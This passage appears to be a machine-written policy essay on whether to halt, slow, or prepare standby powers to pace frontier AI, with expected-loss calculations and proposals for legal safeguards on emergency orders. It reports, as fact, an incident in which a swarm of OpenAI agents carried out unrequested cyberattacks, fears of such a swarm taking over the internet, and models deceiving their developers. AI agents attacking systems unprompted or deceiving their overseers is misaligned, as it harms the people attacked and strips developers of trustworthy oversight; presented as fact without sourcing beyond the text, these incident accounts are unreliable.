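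People who favor slowing AI now expect confirmation of the danger to come too late. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index of AI capabilities grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two, and that the speedup began in April 2024. It was published before the faster progress that Amodei dates to the summer of 2026. He also points to an incident that year in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. The damage was small, but he fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet.

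Some supporters of an immediate halt add that models have already done things, such as deceiving their developers, that people might have chosen a few years ago as triggers for a halt. They accept that a halt would hurt the industry and financial markets, but consider a race to superhuman AI more dangerous. Amodei rejects a halt and wants companies only to slow down.

In the worked example at the start of the report, the response cost 50, and hedging was better than responding at once up to a 30% probability of catastrophe. A modest slowdown might cost 20. If it worked as well, slowing down at once would be better than hedging above 12.5%. If confirmation also had only an even chance of arriving in time, and nobody acted without it, the threshold would fall to about 3%. The case for slowing down now therefore depends at least as much on how late the evidence will arrive as on how likely a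 catastrophe is.

Critics of standby powers worry about who would use them and on what evidence. A government could use an emergency power to punish a company it disliked, and leading developers could agree on limits that kept out new competitors. Someone who distrusts both governments and companies would have nobody left to order a slowdown. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself, and notes that Amodei's company is winning the race he wants to slow. Karpf favours regulation, however, so he objects only to companies holding the power.

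Governments that are prepared to act may do so on weak evidence. In 1976 American officials had a swine flu vaccine ready and used it, although no second outbreak had appeared. Suppose preparation raised the chance that a joint slowdown was ready when needed from 24% to 66%, as in the earlier calculation, and that the slowdown averted 60% of a loss of 1,000 but itself caused a loss of 50. With a 3% chance of catastrophe, the preparation would reduce expected losses by about 6.9. That benefit would disappear if having the power to slow AI also raised the chance of a needless slowdown by about 14 percentage points. If the chance of catastrophe were 1%, an increase of less than five points would cancel the benefit.

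A law could reduce that risk by requiring a finding from an independent auditor before an order took effect, applying the order to every developer above the same capability threshold, and ending it after 90 days unless the legislature renewed it. These limits would make the power slower to use, but an official with no legal power might take even longer to act.

The case for preparation is the strongest of the three, but preparing does not rule out a modest joint slowdown in the meantime, similar to Anthropic's six-week delay. The White House Accord currently has no common capability threshold and does not state what companies must do when a model reaches one. The control standards due under it in January could add both.
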